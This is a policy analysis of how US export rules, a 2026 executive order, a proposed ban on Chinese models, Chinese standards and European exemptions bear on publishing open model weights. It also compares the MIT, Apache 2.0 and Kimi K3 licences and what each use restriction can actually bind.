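American export rules have long excluded technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Published weights therefore generally fall outside them, while sending private weights abroad can require a licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the rules to hosted access as well. On 12 June it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and restored them on 1 July.

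President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes a softer approach, directing federal agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The government uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models the framework covers. Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

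A developer may also stay out of the voluntary framework and publish its weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any intention to require a licence for publishing a model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* finds no penalty for staying out, but points out that developers may still feel some pressure to take part because the government is a large customer for many AI systems. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) adds that the framework could become the basis for stronger federal oversight.

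If a developer takes part, the government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the partners get theirs, so the total delay could exceed 30 days. That would be longer than Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3, but it matters less to American developers, who often take a hundred days or more to publish weights anyway. A bigger problem is that the tests are classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether the framework will cover its model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

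This early access would be most useful if the developer gave the government a version of the model that does not refuse requests, since the government's test may be the last outside one that can change the decision to publish.

### The proposed ban on Chinese models

In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, White House officials floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, along with sanctions and other penalties. RedMonk connects the proposal to what it calls unsubstantiated accusations that Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. An association of small start-ups objected within two days, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed the industry letter against restrictions on open models. The ban was still only a proposal when RedMonk described it.

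Such a ban would apply to the companies that use or host a model, because the US government cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing one. It would also be hard to define. Most new derivatives come from Alibaba's models, and an American company may have fine-tuned one of them several times before a customer sees it, so the government would have to decide whether the result still counted as Chinese.

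### Openness and control in China

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance AI development and security. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights. Webster disagrees because the same speech called for security and controllability, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security.

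Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. It evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doesn't expect fear of dissidents to change this, because the strongest models can require hardware worth millions of dollars and the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than two weeks after his article, so the government apparently didn't consider even that model's hacking capabilities a sufficient reason to intervene.

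TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the committee has recommended that open-source developers work more closely with the communities that use their models to strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly, and clarify who has which security obligations. These recommendations mostly concern the documents and terms that accompany the weights. Chinese developers have official encouragement to publish and advice on what to include, but there is no public threshold above which they must withhold a model.

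### What different licences permit

A developer can put each component under a different licence. Three examples show the range.

| Licence | What it permits | Main conditions | Where developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Use, modification, redistribution and sale | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Mostly code, and some weights |
| Apache 2.0 | The same, with explicit permission to use contributors' patents | Keep the notices and mark changed files; people who sue over patents in the work lose the patent permission | Code and weights, as in Apertus 1.5 |
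| Kimi K3 | Downloading, modification and most commercial use | Large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement | The weights of Kimi K3 |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow use for any purpose, and neither requires the developer to publish its data or recipe. For most users, the practical difference is that Apache 2.0 expressly grants patent rights, which can matter to a company that builds a product on somebody else's code.

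Both licences were written for software, and they fit weights less well. RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. If it does not, a licence based on copyright gives the developer little to enforce, and the developer would have to rely on a contract with the people who accepted the licence's terms. The Linux Foundation wrote a licence for models called OpenMDW, which Nvidia uses for 19 of its own. In August the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve version 1.1, but objections to the licence's definitions may prevent approval.

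Data is different again, because the developer often does not own it, so outside datasets like those in Apertus keep their owners' licences.

Moonshot's licences have become stricter. The Kimi K2 licence required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires a business that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

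The K3 condition would almost certainly disqualify Moonshot from the European exemption, because the Commission lists separate commercial licences for specific uses among the terms that disqualify a model. The K2 condition was closer to a request for credit, which the Commission allows. K3 may also be large enough to count as a systemic risk, in which case it would not qualify for the exemption even under an MIT licence.

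### Whom a use restriction can bind

Moonshot's condition targets companies that are easy to find. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. These companies advertise the models they offer, have lawyers, and can pay. Few other users could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of K3's commercial use will probably go through them. According to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*, Moonshot has sought a share of revenue from large American cloud companies and has reportedly signed similar agreements with smaller ones.

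A ban on cyberattacks or fraud in the same licence would have much less effect. To enforce it, a developer has to learn that somebody broke it, identify them, and take them to court. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot trace misuse to its source, so they usually fail at the first step. Restrictions also tend to disappear from the descriptions of derivative models, so some honest users never see them.

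Hosts can add their own restrictions, so the same weights can come with different rules depending on where people get them. Databricks forbids customers from using Kimi models or their outputs to build competing products, but someone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face has made no such agreement with Databricks. A host that keeps accounts and logs is in the best position to enforce its rules.

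A developer can still use a licence to collect money, require credit, or give a hosting site grounds to remove a harmful copy.

### Where the rules conflict

American export rules can make a cautious release harder than an immediate one. A developer may need an export licence to let foreign partners test a dangerous model before publication, whereas weights published on the first day generally fall outside the rules. Developers should still not publish immediately if a model's risk is close to the acceptable limit, but they may have to begin testing with American partners, which excludes many of the people who maintain widely used software.

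While a company's weights are private, export rules may require it to turn away foreign users. The European Commission accepts identity checks on open-source downloads, but not checks that unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A developer that bars users from certain countries from downloading its weights could therefore lose the European exemption, and its weights might not count as published under American rules.

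TC260's call for clearly defined prohibited uses is also hard to reconcile with the most permissive licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 prohibit no uses, and the Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. A Chinese developer could publish the weights under Apache 2.0 and advise against dangerous uses in the documentation, but that advice would not be binding. A licence that prohibited a short list of seriously dangerous uses might satisfy both TC260 and the European Commission, though not the Open Source Initiative.

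European law exempts providers from some paperwork only if they publish the model's weights, the disclosure that is hardest to undo. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a provider cannot fully recall weights it has published. Avoiding paperwork is therefore a poor reason to publish the weights of a model near the systemic-risk threshold.

A developer that expects copyright lawsuits has a reason to make the required summary of its training data as vague as the template allows. A developer that trained its model on a specialist collection about pathogens has a better reason to be brief, because naming the collection could lead an attacker to it.

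Confidential disclosure would avoid much of this conflict, but the exemption lets open-source developers skip it. The technical documentation they may omit includes evaluation results and details of the training process. It goes to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential, so it adds little risk of misuse. A developer can still prepare it and include the worst-case tests and filtering details that it would not want to publish, so that the evidence is ready if the Commission later decides that the model poses a systemic risk.
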